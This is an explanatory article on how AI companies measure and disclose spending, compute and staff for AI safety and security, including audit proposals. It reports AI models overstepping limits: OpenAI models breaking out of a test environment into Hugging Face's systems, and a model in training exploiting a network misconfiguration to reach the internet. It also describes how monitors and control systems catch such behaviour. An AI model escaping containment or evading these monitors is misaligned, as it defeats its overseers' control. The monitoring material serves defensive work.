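# Company investment in AI safety, security and trust: money, computing power, staff and training

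## What counts as investment in AI safety, security and trust

Company investment in AI safety, security and trust is the money, computing power, staff time and other resources that companies use to keep AI systems from causing harm, protect them from theft and tampering, and make them reliable enough to trust. Some of it comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest comes from the far larger number of companies that buy AI systems or build products on them.

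Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Several proposals for slowing AI development depend on how much of such spending should go to safety. But companies and researchers define "safety" differently, so two honest people can arrive at very different figures for safety spending from the same accounts.

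### Safety, security, governance and trust

Safety work is research and engineering meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to do what its makers and users intend), testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring them in use, and building safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Security work protects models, code and computer systems from thieves, intruders and disloyal staff, and also from the models themselves, now that models act on their own inside company networks. Much of it protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Governance work covers the rules, roles, reviews and records a company uses to decide how people may build and use AI, such as who can approve a release and who must be told about an incident.

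Safety and security overlap more than you would expect from the definitions. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. It screened every action before an agent could take it and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The same screening software, and the money spent on it, would count as safety to someone worried about misaligned models and as security to someone worried about a break-in from the inside.

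"Trust" is the most loosely defined of these terms. Companies usually use it to cover reliability, privacy, fairness and content moderation (control over what a system may say or show). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, groups most of these under "responsible AI". Its examples include a bank that audits its credit-scoring model for different error rates across demographic groups and a messaging app that lets users keep their data out of training. Content moderation tends to get attention when it fails, as it did in July 2025, when the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic language and praised Hitler shortly after its maker, xAI, had relaxed its filters. xAI temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

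Stanford HAI's framework also includes safety, but uses the term more broadly than frontier developers do. Its example is an industrial control system that switches to manual operation when readings go out of bounds. An engineer who builds such a fallback and a researcher who studies whether models deceive their developers both do "AI safety", so a survey that adds up their budgets combines different kinds of work. The aims grouped under trust can also conflict. Stanford HAI cites recent research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, so spending more on trust does not necessarily advance all of them.

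### Companies that build models and companies that use them

Very few companies are frontier developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its duties for models with "systemic risk", according to a statement from its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code requires these providers to give their risk managers people, money, access to information and computing power, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Computing power is the only item on that list that an ordinary compliance department wouldn't usually need. Safety researchers at a frontier developer need AI chips because they study models by training and probing them.

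A company that uses AI models rented from a developer usually cannot retrain them, so it spends on choosing a model, limiting what the model can reach, checking the output and training its staff. In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, business leaders said their responsible-AI spending went to specialist hires, technical systems that they built or bought, and legal services. Most companies with less than $1 billion in revenue expected to spend under $5 million. The information security team was the group most often responsible for AI governance, at 21 percent of companies. Most of this work is governance, some is security, and very little would count as safety research at a frontier developer.

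### The forms investment takes

Investment comes in five forms, and a budget line captures only some of them.

- Money: 22 percent of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue told the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey that they had budgeted $50 million or more for responsible AI.
- Computing power, or compute, usually counted in hours of use of AI chips: OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI, a promise that Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions as a forerunner of current proposals.
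- Staff: Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
- Delay that costs revenue: Anthropic put back the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.
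- Grants to outsiders: Amazon funds university work on alignment through research awards and joint centers, one of the commitments from its safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes.

Money, computing power, staff and training can't simply be added together. If Anthropic moved a hundred engineers from training models to securing them, for example, its payroll might not change, but it would lose the work they would otherwise have done.

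Compute has the same property, which Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines in a model. A developer divides its compute among capability research (work meant to make models more able), safety research and serving customers. Taking extra safety compute from customers reduces their service but keeps new models on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays every later model. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of progress varies with the square root of the compute in capability research, so halving that compute reduces the pace to about 71 percent of its previous level. The scenario starts with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. Doubling the safety share at the expense of capability research would cut capability research's share to 45 percent and slow progress by about 5 percent, since the square root of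 45/50 is roughly 0.95.

Those shares and that square root are assumptions, and the real numbers could be quite different. But the model shows a risk of double counting. Taking compute from capability research also delays that research, so a company that listed both the compute and the delay would be claiming credit twice for the same sacrifice.

Delaying a launch is the hardest form of investment to price because its cost is sales that might have happened, which the company can only estimate and outsiders cannot check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "costly delays" in launching models and argued that a six-week delay is substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

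### Inputs, activities and results

A company can describe its efforts by inputs, such as budget, headcount or number of chips; by activities, such as tests run, flaws fixed or employees trained; or by results, which for safety means fewer or smaller harms. It can keep a pledge about one of these without achieving the next, for example by spending a promised budget without fixing more flaws.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes an agreement under which AI developers are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies will have kept that promise once the auditors are at work, but the auditors might still see too little to catch a problem, or catch one and fail to stop a release. A budget can fail before any new work begins, if the company never spends the money it approved or spends it on existing work under a new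 name.

Activity counts can be large and precise but still hard to interpret. According to Mathur, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count could reflect diligent engineers, very insecure systems, or AI tools that now find flaws people used to miss. Amodei leaned toward the last explanation, saying the scale was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Knowing how many intrusions the fixes prevented would be more useful, but nobody can observe that directly.

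The same gap exists among companies that use AI. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, the share of companies without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. The share that reported an AI incident stayed at 8 percent, and among those companies the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. These figures don't establish that the policies failed, because a company with a policy is more likely to notice and record an incident, and one that uses more AI has more chances to suffer one. A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced incidents. Separating these effects would require comparing similar companies with and without policies, which the survey does not do.

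Some companies set themselves goals for results. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against aims such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that the company directly controls outcomes in some areas and depends on other people, organizations and governments in the rest. Because of this dependence, a company that commits to results can do everything it said it would and still miss the goal, or do very little and benefit from someone else's work.

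### Work that serves two purposes

Even a complete record of inputs would not show which were for safety, because a lot of work makes a model both safer and more useful. Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that is hard to classify. Workers hired by the developer judge a model's answers. Engineers use those judgments to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a 2023 report from inside Anthropic, described the method as a standard technique for improving AI and making it safer. The resulting model is less likely to give harmful answers and is better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

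Dario Amodei has presented this overlap as a strength. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relays his argument that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. That may well be true, but it makes investment in safety harder to measure. If customers would have paid for the work anyway, its cost is weak evidence that a company gave anything up for safety.

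An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the booking rule matters. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute: 4 on studying how models deceive people, 6 on training with human feedback, and 90 on making models more capable. Suppose also that the deception studies do not improve capability.

| Booking rule | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|
| The stated purpose decides, and managers say the feedback training was for safety | 10 percent |
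| Work that advances safety and capability equally counts as capability | 4 percent if managers judge the benefits equal, 10 percent if they judge safety the larger |
| Work with any capability benefit counts as capability | 4 percent |

Soni reports that Anthropic used the middle rule when it published figures on its own research compute in September 2026, and that it called the figures conservative for that reason. The strictest rule comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for checking whether AI companies have shifted compute away from capability research. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capability work and that there are many edge cases.

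The strict rule suits people verifying a slowdown, who want to catch all the capability work and lose little if some real safety work isn't counted as safety. It is a poor measure of how seriously a company takes safety, because it doesn't count feedback training that does prevent harmful answers. The lenient rule counts too much, because almost any product improvement can qualify as safety work if a manager's description is enough.

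Researchers have looked for ways to identify safety work that depend less on how anyone describes it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes measuring whether a safety method also raises scores that track general ability, such as accuracy at recognizing images. The paper calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". Anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, passes this test because researchers can improve it without making the model much more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability work as safety work, and notes that researchers may do this to appeal to funders. It recommends that new safety tests come with a figure for how closely their scores follow general capability, and that developers claim better safety only where safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain.

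This helps more with finished methods than with budgets, because a manager has to assign staff and chips to a project before anyone knows what it will improve.

### Why figures are scarce

No accounting standard asks companies to report what they spend on AI safety. The research group Epoch AI divided three AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, with no separate category for safety, and it could not separate out staff spending for Anthropic. The $8.95 billion in Anthropic's share-sale filing is also a single sum for computing and infrastructure. Gan quotes the company describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chip can run safety experiments and process customer requests at different times, so there is no safety figure unless someone logs and classifies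 each job.

Several recent American state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but these descriptions need not include a budget. Companies' reporting on AI risk more generally is also inconsistent because, without common standards, they interpret the requirements differently, according to *Компаниите не разкриват всички рискове, свързани с изкуствения интелект* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian business paper Banker. Dean and Larsen want companies to include compute figures in their financial disclosures, where false statements carry liability.

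Company secrecy also makes safety staff hard to count. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that leading developers declined to tell a columnist in early 2026 how many people they had working on safety. The columnist then commissioned an outside estimate based on public profiles, which included even people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who hunt for bugs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimate was too low but again declined to give their own numbers. Anthropic added that safety was "not siloed into one function", which may be accurate but also means that different people can reach different totals for its safety staff.

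Anthropic has since disclosed more about its use of computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, describes how the company allocates computing power and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. The reported share of research compute that went to safety was based on one sample week in July.

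## How much money and computing power go to safety

The $8.95 billion in Anthropic's share-sale filing covers safety experiments, model training and customers' requests. Calculating the amount spent on safety requires knowing what fraction went to it, and for a long time outsiders could only guess. In August and September 2026, OpenAI published a percentage for the cost of monitoring its models, and Anthropic published one for the share of its research compute that goes to safety. The two percentages have different denominators, and neither is a percentage of the company's spending.

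### Estimates in dollars

*Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a web page of estimated budgets for the leading developers, puts Anthropic's safety and alignment spending at $400 million to $700 million a year. That is 5 to 8 percent of its estimated costs, compared with 1 to 3 percent for competitors. These figures imply total costs of $8 billion to $9 billion a year. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure alone in six months of 2026, so the dollar range fits a much smaller company. The percentages might still be right, but there is no particular reason to expect them to stay the same when a company's costs more than double.

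The estimate's cost categories also overlap. It lists safety separately from training compute, inference compute (the compute that runs finished models) and staff. A safety researcher draws a salary and uses chips, so the cost of their work could go under three of those headings, and whoever makes the estimate has to choose. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, is listed as an example of safety but could just as well go under training.

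Another outside approach is to look at what the companies publish instead of what they spend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a strong downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's published research. It concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, but conceded that the amount of safety research may not have fallen relative to the rest. The teams that build products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more. A worse flaw for estimating budgets is that a company that published only its safety research would get a perfect score, however much capability research it kept secret. The measure also counts a paper that took one person a month the same as a paper that took a thousand chips.

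### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic disclosed on September 17, 2026, that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week, July 13 to 20, went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of that work. Anthropic's figure excludes work that advanced safety and capability equally.

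The disclosure included a second number, 12 percent, which news reports describe in incompatible ways. Soni describes it as the safety share of research carried out by AI itself, as do Infobae, BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Park (2026), in a detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. Ghaffary wrote more loosely in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring".

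Soni's reading is very probably right. Park gives both percentages as the share of compute that went to safety research, first for all AI R&D and then for the AI-led part of it. Ghaffary's version also fits, except that the word "monitoring" is narrower than the work Infobae lists. Only EconoTimes contradicts Soni's reading outright.

If 12 percent is the safety share within AI-led research, the share in the rest of Anthropic's research must be below 6 percent, and a little algebra gives an idea of how far below. Call the fraction of R&D compute that AI-led research used *f*, and the safety share in the remaining research *s*. Then, in percent:

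6 = 12 × *f* + *s* × (1 − *f*)

Since *s* can't be negative, *f* can't be more than about a half. Suppose *f* was 26 percent, the share of R&D work that Claude led in August. That figure measures work, not compute, so this is only an illustration. Then *s* is about 3.9 percent, and safety's share of compute was about three times as large in AI-led research as in the rest. This could be because Anthropic's agents spend an unusual amount of effort on safety, or because people still direct the largest training runs, which would add a great deal of capability compute to the rest.

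A single week is a small sample for a company whose compute use is uneven. If another large training run had raised total R&D compute by half that week, with the same amount of safety work, safety's share would have been 4 percent instead of 6. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, which would average out such variation. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow frontier AI development together.

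Even with perfect data, compute is an incomplete measure of safety effort. BusinessToday notes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, and Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 case in which Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. Over 800 cumulative hours, the agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap set by the problem, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. The compute cost about $18,000, which is too small to show up in any percentage of Anthropic's total.

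Anthropic's reason for measuring compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power, so an outsider can check how many a company has much more easily than how much thought its researchers give to safety.

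### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI published its percentage a month before Anthropic did, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's percentage covers the extra computing power needed to monitor models while they work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. When a detector finds something worrying, it passes the case to automated investigators that use more compute. These read whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of the model's actions, looking for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the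 system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that all this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting the learned numbers inside it. The overhead applies to research as well as finished products, because training also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model makes many attempts at a task, each of which is inference, and the training process rewards the better ones.

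The figure does not mean 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, or even of its internal inference, as Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, although he still calls it a substantial tax. The compute needed depends on how much OpenAI monitors. In August the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at or above the level of a model called Sol. For a newer model, Astra, it covered every use with tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work, such as frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models.

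Monitoring coverage has since grown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring across most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments where models use tools. If the overhead were still 20 percent, the total would have risen with coverage. But that estimate dates from August, when OpenAI said the overhead varied substantially between workloads, so applying it to the November coverage would be a guess.

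OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the extra compute used by its new safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). It therefore has to pay for that compute out of its margins or take it from other work.

Two cases give some evidence of what the company gets in return. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after that breach, so this result is weaker evidence than a good result on a new incident. A live case in September is more convincing. A model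 in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI's other figure is less precise. Mark Chen, a research executive at the company, reportedly told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved to safety. This measures only the change, not how much safety work OpenAI was doing before. Its size also depends on whether Chen meant a share of all compute or of R&D compute. At a company that uses 60 percent of its compute for R&D, 5 to 10 percent of all compute would be 8 to 17 percent of R&D compute, a very large shift, while 5 to 10 percent of R&D compute would be 3 to 6 percent of the total.

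Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research, while OpenAI's 20 percent is an addition to whatever the company chooses to monitor, so the two figures don't show which company cares more about safety. Anthropic also screens the actions of its internal agents, but Infobae's examples of safety work don't make clear whether the 6 percent includes the computing power for that screening.

### Putting the percentages on one base

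A hypothetical developer has 1,000 chips and uses 600 for R&D and 400 to run models for customers and staff. If safety work takes 6 percent of R&D compute, it takes 36 chips, or 3.6 percent of the total. In reality, R&D and running models overlap, because training involves so much inference.

If the developer monitors 30 percent of its model use with a 20 percent overhead, it needs 6 percent more computing power for model use (20 percent of 30 percent). That adds 24 chips to the 400. This 6 percent is unrelated to the 6 percent for safety research. Monitoring 80 percent of model use would raise the increase to 16 percent, or 64 chips.

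The research figure also depends on the booking rule for work with two purposes. Say that 12 of the 36 safety chips run projects that also make models a little more capable, and that another 60 chips run training that helps safety and capability equally. The remaining 504 do nothing for safety. The same developer could then publish any of these figures:

| Rule for work with two purposes | Safety chips | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
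|---|---|---|---|
| Any capability benefit makes it capability work | 24 | 4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Equal benefits make it capability work (Anthropic's rule) | 36 | 6 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Equal benefits count half as safety | 66 | 11 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Equal benefits make it safety work | 96 | 16 percent | 9.6 percent |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of four, although every chip does the same work in every row. The size of the gap depends on the invented figure of 60 chips for training with equal benefits, and outsiders don't know that figure for a real developer. A developer could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing it as a separate category.

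The same shares of the $8.95 billion in Anthropic's filing come to about $215 million (2.4 percent), $320 million (3.6 percent) and $860 million (9.6 percent). None of these is an estimate of Anthropic's safety budget, because the split between R&D and model use is invented and salaries are missing. Anyone who quotes a dollar figure for Anthropic's safety compute has made an assumption, stated or not, at each of these steps.

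A developer's total computing power is also debatable. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run the developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including those cloud services would raise each developer's total by around 25 percent, which would lower the invented developer's share from 3.6 percent to 2.9 percent.

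### Logging, classifying and auditing compute

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed a procedure that would give outsiders more information. It focuses on capability research, so it includes safety research only as part of the remainder. But outsiders could also use the records they ask for to check the share that goes to safety.

The company first logs every job that its chips run, measured in hours of chip use. An entry for a research job lists the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It also links to any jobs or agents that the job started, and to any agent that started it. These links matter when agents launch much of the company's work, because a small, harmless-looking job can start a large one. An entry for customer use lists the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the conversation. It also includes the transcript,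 unless the customer has an agreement under which the developer stores no data. An entry for a monitoring job links to whatever the job monitors, which would let an auditor compute an overhead like OpenAI's directly.

Next, the company adds up the hours. A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so Dean and Larsen convert everything to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. A company that ran its safety experiments mostly on old chips could raise its safety share by overstating how much work those chips do, so the proposal requires companies to publish their conversion rates.

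AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the strictest in the table above, capability work covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal model use that supports these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example in spare machines, during breakdowns or in new racks not yet in use.

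Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64 percent |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19 percent |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 percent |
| R&D without significant capability benefits | 4 percent |

The last line is 4 of R&D's 68 percentage points, or about 6 percent, close to Anthropic's published share. But the numbers are illustrative, and the line doesn't measure safety research, because it would include any research that does little for capability.

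The company then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The disclosure would first go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later into a channel where false statements carry real liability. Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

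The random sample takes little work and is a rather effective check. If a tenth of the compute in the supposedly harmless category were capability work, the chance that at least one of 30 draws would land on it would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If it were a fiftieth, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. This assumes that the reader of a description can recognize capability work, which is harder when the company writes the description.

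Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a lot to gain by getting around it. The loopholes that worry them most are external compute, where capability work runs on somebody else's chips and is left out of the company's totals, and the misclassification of capability work as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying. If leadership rewards teams for low capability numbers, researchers will find reasons to describe their projects in other terms and managers will accept them, an example of Goodhart's law. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. Executives could still lie, and employees could still conspire without the leadership's knowledge, but Dean and Larsen expect liability to help, because a chief executive and a board who have to sign such a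 statement will want their own staff to check it first.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 percent of compute, including the customer conversations used for training, to 20 percent. If the error is 6 percent of total compute, an auditor could easily confirm a cut of that size. But that error would exceed the 4 percent that goes to research without capability benefits, so the auditor couldn't distinguish a developer that had doubled its safety research from one that had halved it. To measure safety's share, an auditor would have to examine a small part of the database much more closely.

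Anthropic's disclosure falls well short of this standard, but Park lists two additions that would let outsiders test it. One is to publish the category definitions with the numbers, and the other is to rerun the classifier on a random subset of the jobs. The rerun would catch careless or selective sorting, but it wouldn't catch a biased definition, because the same classifier would make the same choice again. Publishing the definitions would expose that bias. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in would be well placed to carry out both checks, if it gives them the data access it has promised.

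### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

For the other large developers, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. It warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data, and it does not break them down into safety and other work.

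The share of computing power that goes to safety is harder to calculate for Google and Meta because their AI groups share chips with the rest of the company. Google had roughly 4 million to 5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly under half. Meta owned about 2.3 million and used a large part of them to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its apps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that it has no definition of a "frontier AI" use of compute, and that it is unclear how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business. Either company would therefore need to state which total a safety percentage was based on. For Google, using the whole company's compute instead of Google DeepMind's could roughly halve the percentage.

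The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates are all American companies or belong to one, so the estimates can't serve as a starting point for Chinese developers. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* estimates 1 to 3 percent for competitors, but this figure has the same weaknesses as the paper's estimate for Anthropic, and applying the range to any particular company would be unwise.

If more developers publish their figures, as Anthropic has urged them to, the amounts will deserve as much attention as the percentages. Suppose that Anthropic and xAI both used 60 percent of their compute for R&D. If Anthropic, with 1 million H100 equivalents, gave 6 percent of its R&D compute to safety, that would be 36,000 H100 equivalents. xAI would need to give about 9 percent of its R&D compute to match that amount. A given percentage also represents more compute as a developer grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's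 computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. A developer growing that fast could halve its safety share over a year and still end up with twice as much compute for safety.

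## How many people work on safety inside AI companies

Developers publish even less about their safety staff than about their safety compute, so the best figures for the largest developers come from outside. An estimate that a columnist published in March 2026 put safety staff at about 3 percent of the workforce.

### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute made the most direct request for numbers in the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. It asked each company to list its teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, describe their work, and estimate their full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" for its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as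 stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two, but none gave staff numbers. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. The lists show which specialties a company has, but OpenAI's eight entries could each have eight people or forty, and some are projects, so the same person could work on several.

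xAI didn't return the survey. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, using material it had collected up to June 3, 2026. A company that doesn't answer questions could have a team that nobody outside knows about, but the March count also found almost nobody. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return the survey either. The institute describes Alibaba's safety work as split between the team behind its Qwen models and the company's security team, and gives no headcount for either.

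### The March 2026 count

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), published on March 18, reports an outside estimate of safety staff at four AI developers. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent, and 119 of them were at Anthropic, according to Mint. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's column, gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which leaves about 50 for Google DeepMind.

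*Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) gives OpenAI's total staff as about 4,500 in March. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organization chart from the news site The Information, gives Anthropic's total as around 3,000 in May.

| Developer | Safety staff | Total staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 (March 2026, Mentat) | About 4,500 (March 2026, Intelligibberish) | About 4 percent |
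| Anthropic | 119 (March 2026, Mint) | Around 3,000 (May 2026, Palazzolo) | About 4 percent |
| Google DeepMind | About 50 (March 2026, by subtraction) | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Two or three (March 2026, Mentat) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai | "10+", technical staff only (mid-2026, Future of Life Institute) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | No number given | Unknown | Unknown |

These numbers are rough, with errors in both directions. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security and protecting users' mental health, and some of the fellows and bug hunters it counted may not be employees. Public profiles also often list only a title such as "member of technical staff", and although Glass.ai tried to include people with such titles, it can't have found them all. Anthropic told Olson that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced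 AI. That is plausible, but Anthropic has payroll records and could have settled the matter by giving its own figure.

The totals also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so safety's share of technical staff is probably higher. If half of Anthropic's 3,000 employees were technical, which is a guess, and all 119 safety staff were too, safety's share would be 8 percent. That is slightly more than safety's 6 percent share of research compute, which Anthropic reported for a week in July, and would fit the company's remark that some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

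The share of OpenAI's employees who work on safety may have changed a lot since March. Intelligibberish reports that the company planned to grow to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI would need about 355 safety staff at that size to keep the share at its March level. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, the share would fall to 2.5 percent.

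### Anthropic's transfers

Anthropic came closer to giving a number on November 30, 2026, in Dario Amodei's essay announcing the delay to its next model. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that they came mainly from reinforcement learning, inference and pre-training (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text). More than 100 others are now following them, including some of Anthropic's senior technical team leaders.

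Anthropic gives up more by moving these people than by hiring the same number, because the three teams they left make its models more capable and cheaper to run. Some of their skills carry over directly. Monitoring a model means running other models alongside it, so an engineer who can lower the cost of inference can also lower the cost of monitoring. However, Anthropic hasn't said how many people moved to safety and how many to security, and isolating a computing cluster from hackers doesn't add to alignment research.

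Anthropic had 5,300 employees on September 30, according to its share-sale filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The 100 further transfers are therefore about 2 percent of staff. If "dozens" means 50, the two groups together are almost 3 percent. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* confirms that the second group is technical too, so it would be better to compare them with technical staff alone, but neither article gives that number. If between half and two-thirds of employees are technical, the 150 people would be roughly 4 to 6 percent of technical staff.

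That is a large move for a company to make in a few months, but Anthropic has also grown very fast. It went from 3,000 to 5,300 employees, and would have needed about 90 more safety staff to keep the share implied by the March count. If Anthropic had hired nobody for safety since March, which is unlikely, most of the transfers would only have restored that share. If safety hiring had kept pace with the rest of the company, the transfers would have raised the share from about 4 percent to almost 7. Anthropic could also move people back once training begins in January, so a count later in 2027 would be better evidence of its safety staffing than the announcement.

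### Counting from directories, job advertisements and papers

Outsiders who can't see a company's payroll have to rely on public information about its staff. Directories show who reports to whom, but they mostly list senior people. Palazzolo's chart of Anthropic names 64 people, including board directors and members of an outside oversight body, so it covers at most about 2 percent of the workforce.

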